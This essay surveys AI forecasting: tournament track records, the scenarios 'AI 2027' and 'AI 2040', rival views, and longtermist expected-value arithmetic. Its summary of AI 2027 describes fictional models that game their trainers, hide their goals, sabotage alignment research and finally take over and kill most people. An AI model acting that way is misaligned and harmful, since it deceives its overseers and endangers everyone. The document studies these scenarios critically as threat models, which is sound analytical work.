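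Avoiding numbers is also difficult. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent, Narayanan and Kapoor said this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a threshold of around 0.015 per cent. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, argues that published figures at least give people something to disagree with, even if both the experts and the forecasters turn out to be wrong.

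Others defend the track record. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) recalls attending an effective altruist conference as a journalist in 2015 and concluding that the movement was wasting its time on AI. He now thinks he was badly wrong, because the people he met had bet their careers on a technology that didn't exist and turned out to be right. He adds that at the end of 2024 Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions about AI in 2025, though they greatly underestimated how much companies would earn. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and by April 2026 spending was on course for $650 to $700 billion.

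Matthews chose his examples after seeing how they turned out, and he now works for Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of the people he praises. He also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists who predicted badly. The 2022 tournament is a fairer test because the organisers fixed the list of forecasters in advance. Its results on AI progress support him. The experts, many of them from effective altruist circles, assigned two and a half times as much probability to the AI results that occurred as the superforecasters did.

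In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) writes that cautious people used to distrust predictions of human-level AI because the predictions rested on speculation instead of clear trends. He says he shares some of that caution, but is no longer sure that it favours long timelines. The tournament's results suggest the same, since the forecasters who underestimated AI progress would have done better by extrapolating the trend.

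But being right about AI progress is different from being right about its dangers, as a commenter on the EA Forum version of Matthews's post observed while agreeing with most of it. The 22 people in the 2023 project agreed that powerful AI was coming this century, but their estimates of catastrophe differed more than 150-fold. People who have predicted benchmark results well are worth listening to about next year's models, but neither side has a track record yet on what those models will do to us.

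### Did forecasting change any decisions?

In 2026 a forecaster who had ranked first for about a year on Manifold, a prediction-market site, argued on the EA Forum that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting. The critic estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it, including tens of millions for the Forecasting Research Institute and millions a year for the forecasting site Metaculus. Other causes, the critic wrote, had got hens out of cages or, in the case of malaria nets, saved about 200,000 lives. The critic knew of no important decision that forecasting had demonstrably improved, and thought it survived because effective altruists enjoy it.

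Josh Rosenberg, the Institute's chief executive, replied that its work had informed AI companies' safety policies and that it had advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. In the one public example he gave, the 2022 tournament had suggested that AI would soon max out most existing benchmarks and that this would do little to settle arguments about risk. This helped prompt Open Philanthropy to offer grants for better benchmarks. He also listed citations in government reports and newspapers, and said that a fairer comparison was with research groups like Epoch AI, whose benefits are also hard to trace.

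The example is real but small, and the funder whose decision changed had also paid for the Institute's work on AI risk. Citations show that people read forecasts, not that they act on them. Influence can also be harmful. One commenter thought that the Institute might have made the companies' policies worse if it had passed on the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk. Rosenberg conceded that forecasting's impact had been "far from the dream" he had for it, and that he was disappointed by typical experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of AI progress. The Institute now wants to use the panel to find the few people who forecast better.

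His main hope is that AI will soon make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, so that an official could get an answer to the exact question they face. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, gives reasons for caution about how close this is. The best-supported claim that AI has matched superforecasters comes from a test in which the AI's Brier score was 0.108 and the superforecasters' median was 0.111. But the test used questions that already had answers, and the AI could have found some of them in its searches. On leaderboards that use only questions about the future, superforecasters were still ahead.

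## Written scenarios of how AI could develop

A written scenario describes one specific path that AI development could take, in order, with dates and numbers. A probability estimate covers every way that something could happen, so you can say there is a 10 per cent chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century without saying which company built the system, what it did or why nobody stopped it. People who write scenarios know that the details will almost certainly be wrong. They write them because working through the steps exposes assumptions hidden in a single number, and because readers can later compare the story with what happened.

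The best-known example, *AI 2027*, has one American company well ahead of its domestic rivals. Writing a scenario requires deciding how many companies are near the front, while giving a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2030 does not. Other people can then disagree with that decision. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) rewrites the story with two strong competitors only a month behind the leader.

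### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo first tried this in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, in *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had all happened, wrote a history of 2023 that followed from it, and continued in this way to 2026. He wanted to avoid starting with an ending and arranging events to reach it, as most storytellers do.

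He got a lot right. In his story, companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model in 2023, and the United States and China are fighting over chips by 2024. In 2025 developers stop trying to make models bigger and instead let them work longer before answering. The models work in teams he called "bureaucracies", which people now call agents. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026.

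He wrongly expected AI-written propaganda and AI censorship to split the internet into separate territories, with conservative Christians running their own email and payment systems. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. And he thought AI agents would come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but developers mostly trained them on problems in maths, coding and web research.

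*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions about 2022 to 2024 and judges 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. Fully right predictions fell from 7 out of 9 for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024. The grading took about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed a little after comments from Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague. Some predictions, such as "the hype is building", are easy to mark generously.

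The essay's record is still impressive for 2021. But people went back to it because it had done well, so its score probably overstates how well such stories do in general. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He answered critics in 2021 by saying they should produce an equally detailed and more accurate story from the same year.

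### Building *AI 2027*

In the 2021 essay, Kokotajlo promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond. He then joined OpenAI, which limited what he could say in public, and the sequel had to wait until he left in 2024. Lifland wrote a first draft early that year. Thomas Larsen, a former safety researcher, joined a few months later, and Romeo Dean, a computer science student, worked on chips and security.

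According to *AI 2027* (2025), the AI Futures Project team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached the end. They then discarded the draft and repeated the process. More than 100 people commented on drafts, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more enjoyable to read.

Alongside the story they published five background forecasts, about computing power, timelines, takeoff, security and AI systems' possible goals. Lifland told AXRP that they had based the story only partly on these forecasts. The computing forecast came early and went almost directly into the story. For the goals, they listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. But they finished the timelines and takeoff forecasts late, when moving the story to 2028 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so these mainly explain dates that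 were already there. The year 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when the project began. The errors that titotal found in the timelines model therefore weakened the published argument for the date more than they weakened Kokotajlo's judgement, which the date originally came from.

The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, role-playing games like those armed forces use to rehearse a crisis. Each takes four hours and 8 to 14 people, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*. Players have included researchers from the leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. The game starts in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Cyberattacks happen in every game, and China sometimes invades Taiwan. Most games end with superintelligence, and a few have ended in a third world war.

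The exercises are a good way to find out what people might do under pressure, including things the authors hadn't thought of. They can't test whether anyone will build a superhuman coder, because every game starts with one already built.

The team first wrote a disastrous ending and then, from the same starting point, a more hopeful one. The second was harder to write. They tried giving people more than a few months to solve the alignment problem, but couldn't make the international politics believable. Lifland worried that a single ending would make the team look more confident than it was.

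### The story

The scenario follows OpenBrain, an invented American company. In mid-2025 AI agents can order a takeaway, but they fail too often to become popular. Coding agents get less publicity but are already changing how programmers work. OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world and concentrates on models that can help with AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50 per cent faster than they would without AI. In mid-2026 China's government starts merging its companies' AI research and sends most new chips to one enormous site beside a nuclear power station. By the end of the year, junior programmers are struggling to find work.

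In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which is nearly as good as the best human research engineers, and in February Chinese spies steal it. Agent-3 follows in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would with humans alone, because experiments still have to wait for computers. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress and computing power for the rest, so overall progress only about doubles. The speed-up then grows quickly:

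| Milestone | Date in the story | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4x |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25x |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250x |
| Superintelligence at every mental task | December 2027 | 2,000x |

Meanwhile, OpenBrain fails to align its models. It rewards them for succeeding at tasks, and can check their honesty only where the right answer is easy to verify. Agent-3 learns to produce whatever looks good to its trainers. Agent-4, which arrives in September, has goals of its own and plans to build a successor that shares them. The researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at alignment research, as if it had been devoting some of its ability to sabotaging the work.

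In October someone leaks the researchers' memo to *The New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to go back to an older model, with China two months behind.

In the race ending of AI 2027, the leading AI company carries on with development. The AI spreads through the government and the armed forces, builds an economy of robots, and in 2030 kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the company brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning people can read, and alignment proves solvable in a few months. But the resulting superintelligence serves a small committee, and the world does well largely because the committee happens to use its power decently. AI 2027 stresses that neither ending is a recommendation.

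### How likely the authors thought it was

The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. In the story, it takes one year to get from a good AI research engineer to an AI better than humans at everything, and they thought this could plausibly happen five times faster or slower. They tried to choose the most likely outcome for major questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved, and accepted that many details were improbable. Lifland gave the particular goals that Agent-4 ends up with a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

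They also couldn't simply write down the most likely event at every point. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month. In each month, the best guess is that it won't happen. But over two years the chance that it happens at least once is:

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52 per cent

A scenario made only of best guesses would have too few strange events. Lifland thinks the one he co-wrote probably does, though adding more would have given critics more to mock.

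### The authors grade themselves

The story contains enough numbers to check. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared it with what had happened by the end of 2025. These are some of the results:

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
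| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

They turned the numerical results into a *pace*. If reality takes 16 months to cover progress that takes 12 months in the story, the pace is 12/16, or 75 per cent. Their overall figure was about 65 per cent. Assuming that it stays the same, you can then stretch the story's calendar:

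months in reality = months in the story / pace

In the story, takeoff begins about 21 months after publication in April 2025 and ends after about 33. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and end after 51, in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The pace depends on how you average the predictions. The 65 per cent figure came from averaging categories, such as benchmarks and revenue. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75 per cent, and their median was 84 per cent. The authors preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they considered less informative than direct measures of ability. For time horizons, the pace was 104 per cent against a typical run of their model, but 66 per cent against the faulty curve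 on their website.

In August 2026 they put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the measures and the method. At 75 per cent, AI would take over coding in mid-2027. They thought the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. The chapter on China was less accurate. It was about right on China's computing power and how far China was behind the best American models, but there was no sign that the government had merged the country's AI projects. Their largest numerical error was on how much the public cares about AI. The survey they had chosen showed no rise, but they thought AI was clearly a bigger public issue than a year before and wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey.

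That last doubt may be justified, but authors who grade their own predictions are more likely to question a measure when it goes against them. The two grades are also not directly comparable, because in August the authors dropped some older predictions. These included the benchmarks for mid-2025, where progress had been slow, and some predictions about computing power, which had been mostly on pace, so it is unclear whether the change raised or lowered the result. Some of the correct predictions were also easy. The authors admit that their description of how companies train models was already true when they published it.

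However, they wrote the numbers down in advance, published their calculations and gave themselves a grade below 100 per cent. Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Participants in a survey of predictions for 2025, which the project later analysed with the website AI Digest and Epoch AI, also overestimated the year-end score on SWE-bench Verified (88 per cent, against an actual 81) and underestimated the AI companies' revenue by about half.

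The bigger limit is that almost all the forecasts graded so far are for the period up to the end of 2026. The authors said at the outset that these mostly extended existing trends and were much better grounded than the rest. Revenue growing on schedule is some evidence about how soon advanced AI will arrive, but hardly any about whether an AI will secretly work against its developers. A scenario in which progress levels off in 2028 could have had the same numbers for 2025.

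### Does detail make a story too convincing?

*AI 2027* reached far more people than any probability estimate. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), millions read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. Bengio recommended it. Others thought it read like science fiction, and Collier thought this of some parts.

The main objection to this form of forecasting is that adding details makes a story seem more likely but actually makes it less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 with professional forecasters. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The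 second group's estimate was about three times as high, although any future with both events also includes the break in relations.

The same thing can happen with *AI 2027*. Suppose a reader gives these probabilities, each assuming that the earlier events have happened:

- AI takes over coding by the end of 2028: 50 per cent
- China steals the leading model: 40 per cent
- superintelligence follows within a year: 30 per cent
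- the AI hides its real goals from its developers: 40 per cent

0.50 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 2.4 per cent

If the theft makes no difference to the other events, leaving it out raises the total to 6 per cent. But the theft makes the story more convincing, because it explains why nobody dares to slow down.

Nor is the danger only 2.4 per cent. As with Carlsmith's six premises, the total leaves out every other route to the same outcome.

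Kokotajlo accepts that a complete story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and he thinks scenarios should supplement ordinary forecasting, not replace it. Writing down every step sometimes shows that a possibility you had dismissed makes sense, or that one you believed in has holes you can't fix. He also says he would never have thought to ask how chatbots would come to talk about their own feelings if his 2021 story hadn't reached a point where they had to do so.

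These are good reasons to write a scenario but weaker reasons to believe one. Readers see only the finished version, after the writers have fixed the holes in the plot, so a coherent plot is mostly evidence that the writers worked hard on it.

The other defence of scenarios is that they can be specific enough to be proved wrong. Nobody can check a forecast like "AI will transform the economy in the coming decades", but the authors predicted a score of 85 per cent on a named benchmark by mid-2025 and were wrong. This is an advantage over most writing about the future of AI, but not over forecasting tournaments, whose questions people can check without any story.

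Reading several scenarios makes people less likely to put too much weight on one. *AI 2027* offered $2,500 for each good alternative scenario. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. They vary by whether AI progress speeds up or levels off and by whether one developer dominates or many compete.

### AI as normal technology

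The best-known rival to *AI 2027* is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology", published the same month (April 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be very large but to take decades, with people in control throughout.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that *AI 2027* treats as one: inventing better methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people to use those products. Each has its own limit on how fast it can happen. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had redesigned their buildings, reorganised work and changed how they trained staff. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection,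 which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more intelligence quickly brings more power. In *AI 2027*, a superintelligent AI out-plans and out-persuades everyone, but they predict that AI won't do much better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people can control AI without perfect alignment by using audits, limited permissions and automatic shut-offs, as with other dangerous machinery. They want governments to make society better at absorbing shocks rather than impose restrictions.

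So far, events fit parts of both views. Coding agents spread extremely fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo point out that Claude Code was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year within months of its release. That counts against a strong version of the slow-adoption view, at least for software, where tests catch many mistakes easily. It is much weaker evidence about adoption in hospitals. The normal-technology view is also harder to check against events, because Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately didn't write a dated scenario.

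In November 2025 members of both teams published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds something like AGI, and that AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagreed about how soon it could arrive. That depends heavily on whether automating AI research would cause the explosion in AI progress described in the second half of *AI 2027*, or whether the need for experiments and real-world testing would slow progress down.

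### *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The deal bans runaway self-improvement by AI. Several companies in several countries develop AI slowly, instead of one company racing ahead, and each government can verify that the other is complying. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the authors hope the extra years would reduce four dangers: losing control of AI, governments having no time to respond, a few companies or countries gaining too much power, and mass unemployment.

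Change is slower in the slowdown scenario than in the alternative, but still very fast. World output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70 per cent a year. By the mid-2030s, 8 per cent of Americans have paid work, and the rest live on a share of the growing economy.

You can't grade a plan the way the authors graded *AI 2027*. Recommending a deal may have been good advice even if none is made by 2030, whereas a forecast of one would have been wrong. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the authors individually give their plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and put the chance of the agreement collapsing or being badly weakened within ten years at about 48 per cent. It could still be a good plan, depending on how the alternatives compare and how much harm a failed attempt would do.

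A detailed story helps readers judge whether a plan would work if governments adopted it, because the writer has to explain who inspects the data centres and how people live without jobs. It helps much less in judging whether governments could be brought to adopt the plan. Friedman's main criticism is that you can't test a policy by assuming the political change it depends on.

One reader of the announcement wrote that the story seems to depend on American leaders accepting by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy must therefore be China policy. The reader also pointed out that the story leaves out an option many politicians might prefer, a government takeover of the AI companies.

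## The expected value of preventing extinction

How much to spend on avoiding a catastrophe depends on how bad it would be as well as how likely it is. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought, though he expected most people to disagree, that the difference between the two wars was far bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and might have descendants for billions of years.

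Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" estimated that if people could settle the local cluster of galaxies, at least a hundred trillion possible lives would be lost for every second of delay. Even so, lowering the risk of never getting there matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of ten million years would use up at most 1 per cent of the available time, so a project that lowered the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

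In 2013 he gave a version that needs no space travel. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years adds up to 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Suppose someone cuts the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or a hundred million expected lives

These calculations assume that a good life that never begins is a loss on the same scale as a death. Some philosophers think creating happy people is morally neutral, so they can reject the argument here. Most of the debate below is between people who accept the assumption, at least for the sake of argument.

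### What $100 buys

Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, and MacAskill turned the idea into a comparison between charities in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They argue that effects on the far future, meaning everything after roughly the next hundred years, are the most important feature of what we do today. They accept that the effects of most actions fade with time, but they think extinction is different. Humanity would almost certainly not evolve a second time, so anything that changes the odds of extinction now still matters in a million years.

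Their estimates of how many people could live in the future include these:

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with conscious digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with conscious digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

In an expected-value calculation, the scenario with the most future lives outweighs the others even if you give it only a small probability. A 0.01 per cent chance that people fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, whatever probabilities you give the other scenarios. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ expected lives as their main estimate, which they consider too low, and repeat every calculation with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴.

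In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill compare AI safety work with distributing malaria nets, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They assume a 0.1 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes.

- Cut in risk from $1 billion: 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵
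- Cut in risk from $100: 10⁻⁵ / 10⁷ = 10⁻¹²
- Expected lives saved by $100: 10⁻¹² × 10²⁴ = 10¹², or a trillion

The table shows how many lives $100 saves on each estimate of the future population.

| Spending | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
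| Malaria nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

AI safety is the only one of the three that does better than bed nets in every column, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth and what it costs to look for them. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Their 0.1 per cent risk figure is cautious, since the surveys they cite gave 1 to 10 per cent. But their claim that $1 billion would prevent 1 per cent of catastrophes rests only on their judgement.

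If 10²⁴ lives are at stake, a project needs only a tiny effect on extinction risk to match the expected value of malaria nets. *A case against strong longtermism* puts the break-even point at a 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ reduction in risk per $100, which is too small for anyone to detect.

Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case for longtermism supports only a "minimal" version, in which a few opportunities to protect the future are extremely valuable. That case doesn't show that the far future should settle nearly every decision, or that it would still matter as much after society had spent heavily on those opportunities.

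### Why a high risk doesn't make safety more valuable

You might expect the case for safety work to get stronger as the danger grows. Thorstad, whose review of Carlsmith's paper gave the lowest probability of all, showed that on simple assumptions it doesn't. In *High risk, low reward* he accepts the longtermists' ethics and changes only the arithmetic. He starts from a model of Ord's, in which every century of human life is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is the value of each century multiplied by the chance of surviving it:

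v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth 4v, or the value of four centuries, if r is 20 per cent, and 999v if r is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for all the later ones, which add up to v/r. The gain is:

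(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The risk has cancelled out. With f = 0.1, the gain is a tenth of one century whether the world is very dangerous or fairly safe:

- r = 20 per cent: the risk falls to 18 per cent, and 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v
- r = 2 per cent: the risk falls to 1.8 per cent, and 0.002 × 50v = 0.1v

When the risk is high, there is more of it to prevent, but anyone saved will probably die in a later catastrophe. A reduction of one percentage point is therefore worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth 0.05v if the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5v if the risk is 2 per cent.

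Thorstad tried to recover the astronomical figures by assuming that later centuries are worth more. Suppose value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times as much as the first, which is worth v. Cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent is then worth about 50,000v if the risk per century is 0.2 per cent, but only 4.5v if it is 20 per cent. If every century is instead worth v, even a 10 per cent cut in the risk of all centuries gains just 0.56v at the higher risk.

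If Greaves and MacAskill's inputs are put into Thorstad's model, with 10 billion lives a century and a constant 20 per cent risk per century, surviving this century is worth five centuries, or 5 × 10¹⁰ lives. Their $100 then saves 10⁻¹² × 5 × 10¹⁰ = 0.05 lives instead of a trillion, which is still twice as many as the same money would save through malaria nets. If AI accounted for 10 points of the 20 instead of 0.1, the same $100 would prevent a hundred times as much risk and save five lives. Under Thorstad's model, safety work is therefore not billions of times better than anything else, but the model doesn't show that it is a poor use of money.

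### The time of perils

Most people who worry about AI believe humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, when it has the technology to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to manage it. They expect that if humanity survives this period, the danger will fall and stay low.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every century after that. Surviving this century is now worth 10,000v, not 5v, so the same 10 per cent cut gains:

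0.02 × 10,000v = 200v

That is 2,000 times as much as before, and only the risk in later centuries has changed. The next table, calculated from Thorstad's formula, shows what the cut is worth for different levels of later risk and for periods of danger longer than a century.

| Centuries at 20% risk | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
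| 5 | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |

So the dangerous period has to be short as well as rare. If you have a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life ahead if you survive, it makes sense to spend a lot on reducing that risk. If the same danger lasts all year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do, so you may as well enjoy the time you have.

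To get the full 200v, the later risk also has to stay very low for about a million years. Ord estimates that natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes alone carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a century, so people would have to reduce the risk from weapons, engineered diseases and AI almost to zero and keep it there.

### Why the danger might end

Thorstad considers several reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds them all too weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for example by acting as one. Thorstad replies that a country with 5 per cent of the world's people already has a stake in preventing extinction, and that caring about everyone would strengthen its reasons by a factor of 20 at most. Aschenbrenner used an economic model in 2020 to argue that richer societies will spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them and they have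 more to lose. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of the risk, while the dangers that worry longtermists most come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend their money optimally, which longtermists deny.

Colonies on other planets would protect people from asteroids, but natural hazards are a tiny part of Ord's 1 in 6 estimate of existential risk. An AI that could take over the Earth would hardly be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they probably won't exist for millennia.

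Thorstad set aside the argument from advanced AI, which most of his opponents rely on, because he thought it raised too many questions for one paper. Part of the argument is that the danger from AI may come only once. A war or an asteroid could happen in any century, so the risk keeps adding up. The British government's Stern Review of climate economics assumed a constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and at that rate the chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than 1 in 22,000. But if people build superintelligent AI and keep control of it, they may never face the danger from AI again. A reply to Thorstad on the EA Forum, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, adds that some suspected dangers may not exist. For example, if superintelligence is impossible, it poses no risk in any century.

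This is a good reason to think that constant-risk models are too pessimistic, but it removes only the danger from AI. Ord's figures leave a risk of about 1 in 15 this century from everything else. If that risk stayed the same, surviving this century would be worth about 15v, and the 10 per cent cut would gain only 0.3v.

The huge estimates also depend on AI ending the other dangers. Supporters of this view imagine one or more superintelligent AIs that share our values detecting engineered viruses, preventing wars and stopping anyone from building a hostile AI. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* breaks this story into 18 premises. Some come from Carlsmith's chain. Others are that the AI would stay aligned indefinitely, that no bad actor would ever control it, and that no unknown danger would take it by surprise. If all 18 were necessary and independent, the whole story would have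 a 0.0004 per cent chance of being true if each premise had a 50 per cent chance, and a 0.56 per cent chance if each had 75 per cent.

Rethink Priorities warns that this calculation may be an example of the multiple-stage fallacy. Several premises are probably correlated, because an AI that could stop every engineered pandemic could probably stop a rival AI too. Some may be unnecessary. Rethink Priorities still thinks it reasonable to give the story a low probability.

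Preventing every catastrophe for a million years might require watching everyone who could cause one. A system strong enough to keep every danger away permanently could also keep a terrible government in power permanently, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill describe a dictator who uses superintelligent AI to crush every rebellion and then hands power to a system with his own goals.

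But the longtermist doesn't need to think that a safe future is likely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk falls to 0.01 per cent after this century and a 90 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent. The 10 per cent cut is worth:

0.10 × 200v + 0.90 × 0.1v ≈ 20v

With a 1 per cent chance of safety, preventing extinction is worth about 2v, so even then most of the value comes from the unlikely case. *Extinction risk and longtermism* puts the chance that something secures our long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent, acknowledging that this is a subjective judgement. A philosophy blogger's *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) makes the same point more generally. Even if there is only a 10 per cent chance that near-zero risk is possible, and only a 10 per cent chance that humanity reaches it before dying of something else, the value of preventing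 extinction falls only a hundredfold.

The reply's arithmetic is right. Thorstad's model gives a small number because it rules out a long, safe future, and anyone who gives that future a modest chance will get a large number. But a commenter on the blogger's post noticed that the new argument needs a technology that can abolish every other danger, while the original needed only a dangerous technology and a large future. People who don't believe in superintelligence have no reason to accept the new assumption.

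### How many people will there be?

Thorstad's other paper on the subject, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023), examines how longtermists calculate their figures. Bostrom's cut of a millionth of a percentage point is larger than it sounds because it applies to the total risk over a billion years. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long, humanity must reduce its risk per century to below about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 20 per cent.

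Estimates for one danger can also go wrong by ignoring other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie calculated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of an extinction-level pandemic by 1 per cent. In one of their models, this saved a year of life for $18 to $50, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years. Thorstad added a 20 per cent risk per century from all causes, and the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. When he also assumed that the spending would reduce the risk only this century, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for good global health charities.

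At a 20 per cent risk per century, the same correction reduces the expected number of future people in Greaves and MacAskill's table from 10¹⁴ to 4 × 10¹⁰ on Earth, and from 10³⁶ to 4 × 10²⁵ in the Milky Way. The Milky Way figure is still larger than their main estimate, but only because Thorstad generously assumes the galaxy is full from the first century.

He also doubts that people will fill the space available. Birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer, and most rich countries have been below replacement level for decades. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if births settle at 1.66 per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 30 billion future lives and Greaves and MacAskill's other figures, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.03 lives, almost exactly as many as $100 spent on nets.

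Projections like this cover centuries, and nobody knows what people will want that far ahead. Thorstad therefore also tested a much more optimistic model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humans start settling the stars within a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, $1 million spent on reducing extinction risk does more good than $1 million spent on global health if the later risk is below about 1.3 per cent a century. When Thorstad allowed each new colony a thousand years to grow before it sent out settlers, the threshold fell to about 0.15 per cent.

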